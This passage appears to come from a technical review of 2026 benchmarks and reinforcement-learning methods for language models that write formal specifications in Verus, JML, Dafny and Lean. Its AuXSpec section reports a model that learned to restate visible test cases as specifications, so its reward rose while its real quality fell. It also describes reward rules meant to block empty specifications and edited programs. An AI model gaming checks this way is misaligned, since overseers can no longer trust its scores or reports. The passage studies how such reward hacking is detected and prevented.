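The researchers inspected the three pairs for which only one direction of equivalence had been proved. They judged these pairs equivalent and attributed the missing direction to a failure of the prover. They take this to confirm that equivalence proofs systematically underestimate quality. That inference is sound for these three pairs, and counting them raises the share of equivalent pairs to at least 41%. For the other 17 pairs, the failed proofs don't settle whether the specifications differ. Inspecting those 17 would have been more informative, because both specifications in each pair accept all the same positive cases,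 so a real difference between them would be an error that the tests had missed.

### Verus-SpecGym makes specifications run

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these failed proofs by running the specification, which is the idea behind nl2postcond. Their benchmark has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with specifications written for Verus, the verifier for Rust programs. A Verus specification is a logical formula that normally only the verifier uses, so they extended a tool that translates such formulas into ordinary Rust code.

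Each task has four kinds of test case. Agarwal and colleagues explain them using the example of a method that should return the first position of a number k in a sorted array, or −1 if k does not occur.

| Kind of case | Example | A faulty specification that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [10,20,20,20,30], k = 20 | The precondition demands strictly increasing items and rejects the input |
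| Invalid input | [3,2,3], k = 2 | The precondition checks only the array's length and accepts the input |
| Correct output | [10,20,20,20,30], k = 24, result −1 | The postcondition makes no allowance for a missing number and rejects −1 |
| Wrong output | [10,20,20,20,30], k = 20, result 3 | The postcondition accepts any position of k, not only the first |

Agarwal and colleagues call a precondition "sound" if it accepts no invalid input, whereas Ye and colleagues call it "complete". Both groups use the two terms the same way for postconditions.

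The valid inputs and correct outputs come mainly from the contest's official tests. Most of the other cases come from "hacks". On Codeforces, a participant may try to break another participant's solution, after it has passed the official tests, by submitting an input for it. An input that the site rejects as invalid becomes an invalid-input case. If the input is valid, the site runs the solution on it and judges the output, which becomes a correct-output or wrong-output case.

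These wrong outputs are much closer to plausible mistakes than those in Coins, because each comes from a program that a person wrote to solve the problem and that had passed the tests. The contest's own judging program labels them, so a correct answer can't count as wrong just for differing from the reference program's, as it can in Coins and nl2postcond. There are also more wrong outputs, an average of 55 per task, along with 21 invalid inputs, 80 valid inputs and 78 correct outputs.

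To decide a case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus finds neither proof, the evaluator compiles the specification into Rust and runs it on the case. For postconditions generated by the two strongest models, running the code decided a large share of the cases, more than Verus proofs did.

The original translation tool could handle simple types and statements about one variable in a fixed range. Agarwal and colleagues added sets, maps and similar types, and statements about several variables, as long as each variable has a bounded range. A specification with a statement about every integer still won't compile, so its author has to restrict the statement, for example to the items of the array. This limit doesn't seem to exclude many tasks, since for at least 86% of them, one or more of the tested models wrote a specification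 that the tool could handle and that passed every test.

The original tool produced proofs that the Rust code means the same as the formula. Verus-SpecGym's version also omits these proofs, which sometimes failed even when the code was good enough for a test. A mistake in translating the formula into Rust could now lead to a wrong verdict. Coins avoids this risk because Rocq checks the original formula.

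### Too weak after all

The models worked as agents that could run commands, read the Verus documentation and revise their drafts. They saw three sample cases per task, none of which required a rejection, and had 75 minutes and $2.50. A specification counts as correct only if it gives the right verdict on every case of all four kinds.

| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and correct outputs | Also rejects all invalid inputs and wrong outputs | Share lost |
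|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 13% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, corresponds to Coins' fourth stage. Of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, a quarter also accepted something they should not. In Coins, the corresponding loss was zero for every model.

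Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this. The Codeforces problems are harder, so a specification can leave out more. The models didn't get a reference program to restate. Coins has no invalid inputs among its deliberate test cases, so it couldn't have caught a weak precondition. Verus-SpecGym has over seven times as many negative cases, and its verdicts come from a proof or a run of the code rather than from a model's judgment. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it refutes the general claim that a specification that passes enough positive tests will be precise.

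When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications in the study, it approved 49 of the 191 (25.7%) that had compiled but failed a test. Judging one wrong output, as in Coins, is easier than judging a whole specification, so the same error rate may not apply there. The result is still a reason to want a proof or a run before recording a rejection.

GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve the problems that it failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks that have one correct output per input and for which the model wrote a wrong specification. For 153 of them (81.8%), it wrote a Python program that passed the tests, so its failures didn't come mainly from misunderstanding the problem. One common fault was to omit a guarantee about the input given in the task description, such as a structural property of every valid input. Another was to accept a valid but suboptimal answer when the task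 requires the best one.

A low score can also come from specifications that don't compile. For the three open models at the bottom of the table, these account for most of the results in several of the four kinds of case. The test suites seem to have enough tests. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of smaller suites, adding tests exposed many more faulty specifications at first and then progressively fewer, much as adding mutants did for Zhang and Zhai.

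### Spec-Harness and the undecided cases

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) instead give the model a Java method with its name removed, and the model must describe what the code does in JML, a specification language for Java. Studies of this task usually report how often a verifier can prove that the code meets the specification, but an empty specification always passes that check, as the first section explained.

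Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that had passed it, from six language models and two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in another 5.6% the model had changed the code.

Their harness gives each specification four scores, one for each kind of case in Verus-SpecGym. The valid inputs and correct outputs come from running the method. Invalid inputs make the method crash or run forever. Wrong outputs are made by slightly changing correct ones, such as by adding 1 or 2 to an integer. The four scores show a programmer or an agent which part of the specification to change and whether to tighten or loosen it.

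One of their examples is a method that switches the case of a letter and leaves every other character alone. A model wrote the precondition that the character lies between "A" and "z", and the postcondition that a lowercase letter becomes some uppercase letter. The verifier accepted this specification, but the precondition is too strong because it excludes "+", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition is too weak because it lets "b" become "Q" and doesn't constrain the result for uppercase letters.

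In his 2024 study, Lahiri, one of the paper's authors, counted a failed proof on an altered output as a rejection. Spec-Harness instead counts only successful proofs. For each case, the verifier tries to prove that the specification accepts it and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If both attempts fail, the case is undecided and is excluded from the calculation.

This is fairer than Coins, where one undecided positive case fails the whole specification. But leaving out undecided cases means assuming they would have turned out like the decided ones. The cases a verifier can't decide tend to involve the more complicated clauses, which may also be more error-prone. A range like the one Ye and colleagues report would show how much the result depends on this assumption.

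Misu and colleagues call a postcondition adequate if, among the decided cases, it accepts at least 75% of the correct outputs and rejects at least 75% of the wrong ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications reached that level. Another 18.9% were true but very weak, accepting every correct output but rejecting fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.

Houdini, one of the older tools, shows why preconditions need their own tests. It starts with a long list of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier can refute. The verifier assumes preconditions instead of checking them, so Houdini keeps contradictory ones. Its output passed the verifier on 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark, the highest pass rate on that benchmark, but only 2% of the methods got an adequate postcondition. In 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid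 input, so the code met the specification whatever it did on those inputs.

Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications without seeing the scores. The combined 75% criterion agreed with their joint verdict on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs, which a separate score covers but the combined criterion does not. This modest agreement suggests using the four scores more to diagnose problems in a specification than to give it a final grade.

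The scores did help as a diagnosis. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote adequate specifications for 75% of the methods in one benchmark when it saw the scores as it worked, up from 60% without them, and for 41% in another, up from 25%. The final tests were different from those used for the feedback. Claude Code also improved, but the share of its specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74% on the first benchmark and from 68% to 45% on the second. Its stronger postconditions were harder to prove within the limit of ten tool calls. For three of the six combinations of agent and benchmark, the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

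### When a verifier rejects a mutant

The same ambiguity affects checks that alter the program instead of its output. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real bug reports from Python projects, each with a corrected implementation and a proof that the implementation meets the specification. One of their quality checks changes a single operator in the implementation and tries to verify the altered program, called a mutant. If verification fails, the specification has killed the mutant. If it succeeds, the mutant survives, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign of a gap in the specification. They accept a specification only if it kills a high proportion of its mutants.

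One of the bugs cut off the edges of plots. The corrected code goes through a list of points and tracks the smallest and largest coordinates. For the left edge, it replaces the current minimum whenever it finds a point with x < minimum. The specification requires that no point lie outside the resulting box and that each side touch a point.

Suppose the check changes < to >. The code now moves the left edge to the right, and for the points (0,0) and (1,0) it returns 1 instead of 0. The specification rules this out, so verification should fail, which means the mutant is correctly killed.

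Now suppose the mutation changes < to ≤. The code sometimes replaces the minimum with an equal number, which doesn't change the result. The mutant is still correct, so it meets the specification. If the verifier finds a proof, the mutant survives and wrongly suggests a gap in the specification. If the verifier finds no proof, perhaps because the old proof no longer fits the altered code, the check records a kill, as if the specification had caught a fault.

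A survivor means either that the specification is weak or that the change was harmless. A kill means either that the specification really rejects the change or that the prover failed to find a proof. A weak prover therefore inflates the score, as it does with Lahiri's altered outputs. It also makes another check easier to pass, the one requiring the original faulty code to fail verification.

Misu and colleagues measured how much this matters for an earlier benchmark, FormalBench, which scores Java specifications by the share of mutants that fail verification. In a sample of specifications, only 27% of these failures came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Another 32% were timeouts, and 40% were other failures in the altered code, such as a range check that the verifier couldn't prove. Because all of these count toward the score, even an empty specification, which permits everything,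 scored 0.09 for the method that changes the case of letters.

Still, on the 55 rated specifications where the score was defined, it matched the students' judgment of completeness more closely than the corresponding Spec-Harness score did (rank correlation 0.72 against 0.45). A kill rate can evidently rank specifications well even if most of the individual kills prove nothing. These figures come from one Java verifier and don't apply to the three verifiers that Ma and colleagues used, but they are a good reason to ask how many kills in any such rate are real.

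One input is enough to confirm a kill if the specification rejects the altered code's output on it. The points (0,0) and (1,0) are such an input for the first mutant. When a mutant survives, it is harder to show that the specification is not at fault, because that again requires an equivalence proof, this time that the altered program agrees with the original on every input.

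## SpecRL and AuXSpec in 2026: test results as a training reward

A gap in a test suite produces wrong scores when researchers use the suite to evaluate models, and it also affects what a model learns to write if they train it on the test results. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, a program computes a reward for each, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A specification that passes every test but is wrong on untested cases gets the same reward as a correct one.

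Suppose 5% of a model's specifications are correct, 1% are wrong but pass every test, and 94% fail. If training eliminated the failures and kept the ratio of the other two groups the same, one specification in six would be wrong. The share would be higher if wrong specifications that pass were easier to write than correct ones. Specifications written to express the intent might pass 40% of the time, while those that copy the expected outputs pass nearly always, so the reward favours copying.

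An audit of a test suite may not hold for a model trained on those tests. The 20 specifications that people inspected for Verina came from models presumably not trained on its tests. A model that has tried thousands of times to pass such tests could make different mistakes.

### SpecRL: a reward for rejecting wrong outputs

Huang and colleagues train models to annotate existing Dafny programs. The model sees a program without its specifications and adds preconditions, postconditions and the hints Dafny needs for a proof. Because even an empty specification can pass Dafny's verification, SpecRL adds a reward for ruling out outputs that the code never produces. It prepares the tests before training:

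1. A script selects one method and turns its specification into a predicate called SpecCheck, which is true when the precondition fails or the postcondition holds.
2. The script compiles the predicate and drops the program if this fails, for example because a condition ranges over all integers.
3. A language model proposes about five inputs, and the script runs the method to get the correct outputs.
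4. The language model proposes about three wrong outputs for each input, aimed at likely weaknesses such as off-by-one errors.
5. Another language model looks for kinds of wrong output that might still get through, and the script adds tests for them.

The result was 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs, at a cost of about $250. During training, the script builds a new SpecCheck from each specification the model writes and runs it on the stored tests. The specification's score is the share of wrong outputs that its SpecCheck rejects.

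The paper's main example is a method that returns the largest item of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification has the precondition that the array is not empty, and requires the result to be at least as large as every item. The stronger one has no precondition and also requires the result to be one of the items if the array is not empty.

| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
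|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | 99 | accepts | accepts |
| Score | | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Both specifications accept 99 for the empty array, because neither postcondition restricts the result when there are no items. Adding a clause that requires −1 for an empty array would raise the stronger specification's score to 4/4. It wouldn't raise the weak specification's score, because that precondition excludes the empty array, which makes SpecCheck true whatever the postcondition requires. A model therefore can't raise its score by excluding difficult inputs. The contradictory preconditions that Houdini keeps would score zero under this measure.

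The full reward is the sum of four parts: 0.05 if the script can extract Dafny code from the model's answer, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if Dafny verifies it, and up to 0.50 in proportion to the specification's score on the tests. If both specifications in the table verify, the weak one receives 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875.

SpecRL compares eight answers for the same program and trains on how far each one's reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose two answers verify, one with a strong specification that earns 0.875 and one with a weaker specification that earns 0.625, while the other six compile but don't verify and earn 0.20. The average is about 0.34, so training makes even the weaker specification more likely. Once half the answers earn 0.875 and half earn 0.625, the average is 0.75, and training makes the weaker specifications less likely. A yes-or-no reward for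 verification would give the strong and weak specifications the same score.

### What stops a specification from rejecting too much

None of these tests checks that a specification accepts a correct output. The postcondition "false" would reject every wrong output and so get a perfect test score. The verification step guards against this, because Dafny can't prove that a working method meets a postcondition that the method's output violates. Such a specification gets a reward of at most 0.20, since the test score counts only after verification. Verification gives stronger protection than a set of positive tests, because the proof covers every input that the precondition allows.

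Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the verification part of the reward. Its specifications rejected 29.4% of the wrong outputs, compared with 22.2% under the full reward, but Dafny verified fewer of the specifications than before reinforcement learning. Removing the test score instead lowered the rejection rate from 22.2% to 19.1%.

Other rules set the reward to zero if the model changes the program, adds an assumption that Dafny accepts without proof, or writes an empty condition such as "ensures true". Without the last rule, an empty specification that verifies would earn 0.50 and a serious attempt that fails verification only 0.20, so the model might learn to write empty specifications. The researchers present this as a precaution and don't report a case where a model exploited the complete reward.

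### Small absolute gains on longer programs

The models were four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that had already been fine-tuned on Dafny. They trained on 4,389 programs translated from Python. The main evaluation used 232 programs translated from programming contests. These programs average 227 lines and almost six methods. The table shows the results for the largest model, with eight attempts per program. ReForm is an earlier training method whose reward depends on whether Dafny can prove that the generated specification implies the dataset's reference specification.

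| Model | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| With a ReForm-style reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| With SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.1, for comparison | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The improvements of 49.96% and 26.46% in the paper's abstract are relative, and each amounts to less than six percentage points. More precise specifications probably helped with verification too, since the proof of a method relies on the specifications of the methods it calls.

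The rejection rates seem to include rejections by specifications that failed verification. The share of rejected outputs exceeds the share of verified programs in every row, which couldn't happen if unverified specifications counted as zero. The experiment without the verification reward also suggests that these rejections are counted, even when the specification is too strong. Part of the gain from 21.4% to 27.0% could therefore come from specifications that also reject correct outputs. This problem doesn't affect the increase in verified programs.

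One example in the paper shows why tests may provide a better reward than a proof against a weak reference. The method checks whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference postcondition says only that if the answer is true, a matching item exists, so it allows a method that always returns false. The model trained with the ReForm-style reward added that the answer must be true if the first item matches. The resulting postcondition implies the reference, so it already earned full reward, although it rejects only five of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with SpecRL wrote that the answer is true exactly when some item matches, which rejects all eight.

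SpecRL scores specifications against the code, so it rewards a specification that exactly describes a faulty program. It also penalises one that deliberately permits several correct answers when the code returns only one.

### VeriSpecGen: learning by imitation

Models can also learn from tests by imitating specifications that passed them. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Lean with a system called VeriSpecGen.

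VeriSpecGen splits an English description into separate requirements. For a function that finds the most frequent item in a list, these might be that the list is not empty, that no other item occurs more often than the result, and that ties follow a set rule. A language model writes tests for each requirement and records which requirement each test belongs to. If a specification accepts 2 as the answer for [1,2], the failed test is linked to the rule for ties, so the model can repair that clause without changing the others. Lean tries to prove each test result, and another model judges the results Lean can't prove. After all tests pass, the system generates more tests designed to break the specification.

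With up to 25 rounds of repair, this process raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Verina from 59.0% to 86.6%. Ye and colleagues then ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 11,981 contest problems and got an accepted specification for 6,842 of them. They trained smaller models on the steps of these successful runs. Training on 121,531 of the steps raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 29.4% to 47.6% with one attempt and from 41.7% to 63.9% with ten. Training on only the 6,842 finished specifications raised its one-attempt score only to 30.4%.

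If a wrong specification passes VeriSpecGen's checks, the model is trained to imitate it. But the model isn't rewarded for finding more such specifications, so it is less likely to learn to exploit the tests than a model trained with reinforcement learning.

### AuXSpec: two versions of each postcondition

A training reward has to be quick to compute, and proving every test case in Lean is too slow. SpecRL avoids these proofs by dropping programs whose specifications can't run. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind VerusEval) keeps such specifications and adds a second version that can run. The original postcondition is declarative, which means it states what makes an output correct. The added postcondition is meant to give the same verdicts in a form that Lean can evaluate on each test.

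Sometimes Lean can derive the executable version. One problem asks whether an array contains two or more neighbouring items whose sum is a multiple of k. Under the declarative postcondition, the answer is true exactly when there are a start position, an end position and an integer n such that the items between the positions add up to n·k. Lean can't try every integer, but the positions can't lie beyond the end of the array, and Lean can check whether k divides the sum instead of searching for n. Once a model has supplied a proof that this bounded condition is equivalent to the original postcondition, Lean can turn the original into a computation. The automatic route worked for 35.5% of the 3,037 problems in the dataset.

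For the others, a model writes the executable version separately. In one problem, the task is to count the subsequences of a list that consist of some zeros, then some ones, then some twos. The declarative postcondition defines the answer as the size of the set of all suitable choices of positions, modulo 10⁹ + 7. The executable version goes through every subset of the positions and counts the suitable ones. The list [0,1,2,2] has 16 subsets of positions, three of which qualify, so the answer is 3. This method would be far too slow for the longest valid input, which has 100,000 items, but it is quick on short tests.

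Each file also contains a theorem stating that the two versions agree on every valid input. For the automatic route, the theorem holds by construction. For separately written versions, nobody proves it during training, because AuXSpec is designed to avoid that work. The tests therefore never evaluate a separately written declarative postcondition, the one people would use in a correctness proof. Proofs and expert review later revealed errors in some accepted specifications.

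### The acceptance rules

AuXSpec uses the same rules to select training data, compute rewards and score models. Each rule is meant to block a different way of getting a poor specification accepted.

| Rule | What it is meant to block |
|---|---|
| The file compiles and contains no forbidden commands | Using a placeholder or a new axiom to skip checks that Lean normally makes |
| The precondition and executable postcondition pass the frozen tests | Giving a wrong verdict on a known case |
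| The test lines match the frozen tests, and enough of them use the specification | Changing an expected result, or adding tests that are always true |
| A model judges the postcondition faithful | Leaving out a requirement in the problem description that the tests don't cover |
| A model judges it non-tautological | Restating an algorithm for the answer instead of saying what makes an answer correct |
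| A model judges the executable version complete | Rejecting correct outputs on inputs outside the tests |

"Frozen" means that the tests are fixed before any model writes a specification. Each problem has nine tests: three valid inputs with their correct outputs, three invalid inputs, and three valid inputs with wrong outputs. The model's prompt includes all nine.

The tests are visible, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the negative tests in particular act as part of the problem statement rather than as a hidden filter. When they generated the dataset, only 8 of 3,276 specifications failed the tests with invalid inputs after passing those with valid inputs. Only 4 of 3,195 executable postconditions accepted a wrong output after accepting the correct ones. The eight failures came from five problems, and in four of those problems the input labelled invalid was actually valid. The repair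 step still narrowed the precondition until it rejected that input, so the mislabelled tests made correct preconditions too strong.

The reward depends on the first stage at which a specification fails:

| First failure | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answer has the wrong format | 0 |
| File doesn't compile | 0.1 |
| Specification fails a test | 0.2 |
| Test lines don't match the frozen tests | 0.1 |
| Judge finds a tautology | 0.1 |
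| Judges find another fault | 0.4 |
| None | 1 |

A tautological specification passes the tests but deliberately earns less than one that fails them. In a group of 16 answers where none is fully correct, a reward of 0.3 would put tautologies above the average and make them more likely. A model also earns nothing if it writes special cases for the test inputs, uses the precondition to exclude any of them, or returns a failed specification unchanged when asked to repair it. A specification that builds a list of candidates and checks each one earns 0.4 during training, although the final evaluation accepts it.

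### The scores on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, on about 19,000 examples, many of which were accepted answers from earlier versions of the 27B model. They then used reinforcement learning on 13,637 tasks, which included writing programs as well as specifications. The table gives the share of problems with an accepted specification. AuXSpec-Test is the team's own set of 300 LeetCode problems. The Verina results are for prompts without test cases, as in the original benchmark.

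| Model | AuXSpec-Test, pass@1 | AuXSpec-Test, pass@4 | Verina, pass@1 | Verina, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| AuXSpec-9B | 58.6% | 82.7% | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.5% | 14.3% | 7.2% | 21.9% |
| AuXSpec-27B | 65.7% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 81.3% | 77.8% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 83.7% | 69.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 59.7% | 42.1% | 73.5% |
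| VeriSpecGen-30B | – | – | 47.6% | 63.9% (pass@10) |

The rise from 14.3% to 84.3% on AuXSpec-Test shows that the 27B model learned to satisfy AuXSpec's acceptance rules. It is much weaker evidence that the specifications match the intent, because those rules also supplied the reward. Although the problems are new to the model, it already knew the format, the visible tests and the kinds of judge from training. The same problem affects the comparison with Claude Opus 5, which had no training on this format.

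Much of the gain also comes from learning to write valid Lean. During reinforcement learning, the share of the 27B model's answers that failed to compile fell from 49.0% to 15.5%. The low starting scores depend on the setup too. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0% on Verina with one attempt in AuXSpec's setup, while VeriSpecGen measured 14.7% for the same model with its own prompt and software.

This small model also allows a fairer comparison of the two training methods than the table, where AuXSpec-27B starts from a newer model than VeriSpecGen-30B. Starting from Qwen3-4B, AuXSpec's method reached 54.2% on Verina with one attempt, and VeriSpecGen's best version reached 30.3%. AuXSpec's fine-tuning alone gave only 6.9%, so reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues describe VeriSpecGen as the previous best among open-source specification models, but its weights are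 not public, so they used its published scores.

Verina is a more independent check because other people wrote its reference specifications and tests, and its score doesn't depend on AuXSpec's model judges. AuXSpec's fine-tuning data also excludes the LeetCode problems that Verina's tasks link to. High scores on Verina make it unlikely that the models learned only to fit the nine tests in the prompt.

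But Verina's score also comes almost entirely from tests, so both benchmarks can miss the same errors. For example, a model could do well on both even if it had learned to write postconditions that are too strong, accepting only one answer when a task has several correct ones. AuXSpec's training excludes contest problems that accept more than one answer, because a single reference output can't label them, and Verina's tests seem to list only one correct output per input.

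### A model that copied the tests

In one of AuXSpec's experiments, a model exploited a test-based reward. Wang and colleagues trained a version of the 9B model without the judges, so every specification that passed the tests earned the full reward. The model learned to restate the given test cases as the specification.

In an invented example for removeElement, such a postcondition could require only that the result for [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2 be [1,2,4,5]. It accepts the correct output and rejects all three wrong ones that Verina lists for that input, but it accepts any output for every other input.

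The reward kept rising while the specifications got worse. By steps 141 to 150, 84.7% of the specifications written during training earned the full reward. On AuXSpec-Test, which still used the judges, the single-attempt score peaked at 35.8% at step 100 and fell to 20.0% at step 150. Tautological specifications rose from 1.9% of answers at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150.

The next table compares this version with one that kept the judges but never ran the tests. All scores are for one attempt, and the versions had been trained on similar numbers of problems.

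| 9B model | Training problems seen | AuXSpec-Test | Verina, no tests in prompt | Verina, tests in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 10.1% | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| Full reward | 4,162 | 34.9% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| Judges only | 4,111 | 24.3% | 65.1% | 72.8% |
| Tests only | 4,556 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 88.4% |

The model trained only on tests scores lowest of the three trained versions when it can't copy the tests from the prompt. It scores highest in the last column, where it can, so a benchmark that showed the tests to the model would have ranked it first.

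The table also complicates the paper's conclusion that training with an execution-based reward makes specifications more faithful to the problem description. On Verina without tests in the prompt, leaving out the tests during training lowered the score by only about two percentage points, compared with about 15 for leaving out the judges. Running the tests helped more on AuXSpec-Test and in writing programs. Each version had only one training run, so small differences could be chance, but the judges seem to have done at least as much as the tests to keep the specifications faithful.

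With the full reward, copying never became the dominant strategy. Fewer than 0.2% of the specifications written during training triggered the rule against special-casing or copying tests, and the judges rejected about 8% as tautologies.

The later part of the 9B model's training with the full reward shows a less obvious warning sign. Between step 210 and the final step, 434, the model's score on AuXSpec-Test rose from 46.7% to 58.6%. Its score on Verina rose from 84.8% to 87.0% with tests in the prompt, but only from 73.4% to 73.7% without them. The paper cites an increase on Verina from 37.3% to 87.0% as evidence that the model learned more than the tests, but those are the scores with tests in the prompt. The increase without them, from 34.9% to 73.7%, still supports the argument, but nearly all of it came in the first 210 steps.

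The gap between the two Verina scores doesn't prove that the model was copying, because test cases can also clarify an ambiguous description. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no AuXSpec training, improved from 42.1% to 85.1% when its prompt included test cases. The last 12 points gained on AuXSpec's own benchmark brought no measurable improvement on Verina when the model couldn't see the tests. However, Verina has only 189 tasks, so a real gain of a few points could go unnoticed.

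## What tests missed: audits by proof and by expert review

In AuXSpec, Wang and colleagues trained models to pass tests and measured their progress on two benchmarks that also rely on tests. They therefore checked many of the accepted specifications without tests. They tried to prove in Lean that the two versions of each postcondition agree, and team members compared 400 specifications with the English problem descriptions by hand. The proofs and the manual comparison found mostly different errors.

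### Five errors that can pass every test

A specification can be wrong on inputs that no test covers. Suppose it defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4. It passes tests with 2023, 2024 and 2028, but it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. The tests miss this error because none of them uses a century year.

A suite can also lack the kind of wrong output that would expose a faulty specification. The sum-based candidate for removeElement rejects outputs with a changed or missing item but accepts the right items in the wrong order. AuXSpec's negative tests leave out reordered outputs. A language model proposes several kinds of wrong output, such as near misses and suboptimal answers, and the software discards any that merely reorder the reference program's output, probably because some problems allow a list in any order. Where order matters, though, none of the negative tests can reveal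 that a specification ignores it.

The opposite error is to reject a correct answer because the reference program gives a different one. In the earlier array search, if the test for finding 7 in [7,3,7] lists only position 0 as correct, it can't expose a specification that wrongly rejects position 2. Tasks with several correct answers are common. When Wang and colleagues tried their larger model on ICPC-Eval, they left out 28 of its 118 programming contest problems because answers to those problems can't be judged by comparison with a single expected output.

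Tests also tend to use small values. AuXSpec rejects any test with a list or string of more than 128 items, because longer ones could exceed the time limit, although some of its problems allow 100,000 items. Suppose a postcondition is meant to require that n be prime, but its executable version checks only the divisors from 2 to 10. It gives the right answer for every n up to 120 but wrongly accepts 121 (11 × 11).

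Finally, the tests may never evaluate the faulty clause. One of AuXSpec's declarative postconditions had a clause of the form "for every i, i < n → A ↔ B". The intended meaning was that A and B are equivalent for every position i below n, but Lean parses the clause as "for every i, (i < n → A) ↔ B".

For example, let A be "answer i is true" and B be "item i is positive", and take a position i beyond the end of the array. There i < n is false, so the implication is true. If Lean fills in 0 for the missing item, B is false. The two sides differ, so the clause fails and the postcondition rejects every output. The tests run the executable version, so they all still pass if that version has the intended meaning.

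In all five cases, the generated specification could not be proved equivalent to a correct reference specification, because the two differ. A capable prover could also supply the counterexample. For [7,3,7], this works only if the reference allows both positions. If the reference demands the first one, as the generated specification does, the proof succeeds and hides the error.

AuXSpec's theorem doesn't involve a reference specification. It compares only the declarative and executable versions, so an error in both goes unnoticed.

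| Error | Counterexample | Does AuXSpec's theorem expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Century years follow the ordinary rule | 1900 | Only if one version has the right rule |
| Order of the items ignored | [5,4,2,1] for [1,2,4,5] | Only if one version checks the order |
| First position demanded | Position 2 in [7,3,7] | Only if one version allows every position |
| Divisors tried only up to 10 | 121 | Yes, if the declarative version covers all divisors |
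| Clause grouped wrongly | Any correct output | Yes, if the executable version has the intended meaning |

### Proof attempts on 3,037 problems

All 3,037 specifications in AuXSpec's dataset had passed their tests and the model judges before anyone tried to prove the corresponding theorems. Language-model agents then split each theorem into lemmas and proved them one at a time. Lean checked the proofs, and a separate program confirmed that no agent had changed the specification or added an axiom.

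The attempts exposed faulty statements in 31 problems (1.0%). For 26 of them, the agents found a valid input on which the two versions disagree. The other five use floating-point arithmetic, whose operations Lean treats as black boxes, so it could neither prove nor refute the theorem. Wang and colleagues repaired all 31 and then proved the theorem for them too.

In 19 problems, the fault was in the declarative postcondition, which the tests often don't run. It was in the executable postcondition in 10 problems and in the precondition in 3, with one problem counted twice. A precondition that is too weak can cause a disagreement because it admits inputs that neither postcondition was written to handle.

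The 1.0% figure includes 1,079 problems on which the proof could not have found a fault, because Lean had derived the executable version from the declarative one, which guarantees that they agree. The 31 faults must therefore have come from the other 1,958 problems, a rate of about 1.6%.

The agents took a median of about eight minutes per proof on the problems for which Wang and colleagues recorded the time. That is fast enough for checking a dataset but too slow for computing a training reward. The larger model wrote or repaired about 251,000 specifications during reinforcement learning, and roughly a quarter received the full reward. Proving only those, one after another at eight minutes each, would take most of a year.

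### What a human reader found

One team member with Lean experience reviewed all 300 problems in AuXSpec-Test, the dataset's benchmark portion. The reviewer compared every component with the English description without help from a model. An error counted only if they could give a test case that exposed it and a corrected file that still passed the original tests.

The review found errors in 21 problems. The team also proved that each reference program meets its specification, which exposed an error in one more problem and brought the total to 22 (7.3%). The faulty components were ten postconditions, ten programs and three preconditions. Six of the faulty preconditions and postconditions came from the 72 easy problems and only one from the 73 hard ones, although with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.

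Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors in specifications by how they came to light, this time including those that proof attempts had exposed in the same 300 problems. There were 14 in total:

- The reviewer alone found nine. For each of these, the agents had already proved that the two versions agree.
- The reviewer and the proof attempts both found three.
- Proof attempts alone found two, after the reviewer had passed them.

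The nine proofs were valid because both versions contained the same mistake. This isn't surprising, because AuXSpec shows the finished declarative version to the model that writes the executable one, and instructs it to follow that version clause by clause so that the equivalence will be easy to prove. If the declarative version misrepresents the problem, the executable version repeats the error.

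The reviewer missed two errors. One was the wrongly grouped clause, which a person naturally reads the way its author meant it. The other was a comparison of distances in floating-point arithmetic. A proof depends on how Lean interprets the text, so it catches notation errors that a reader corrects without noticing.

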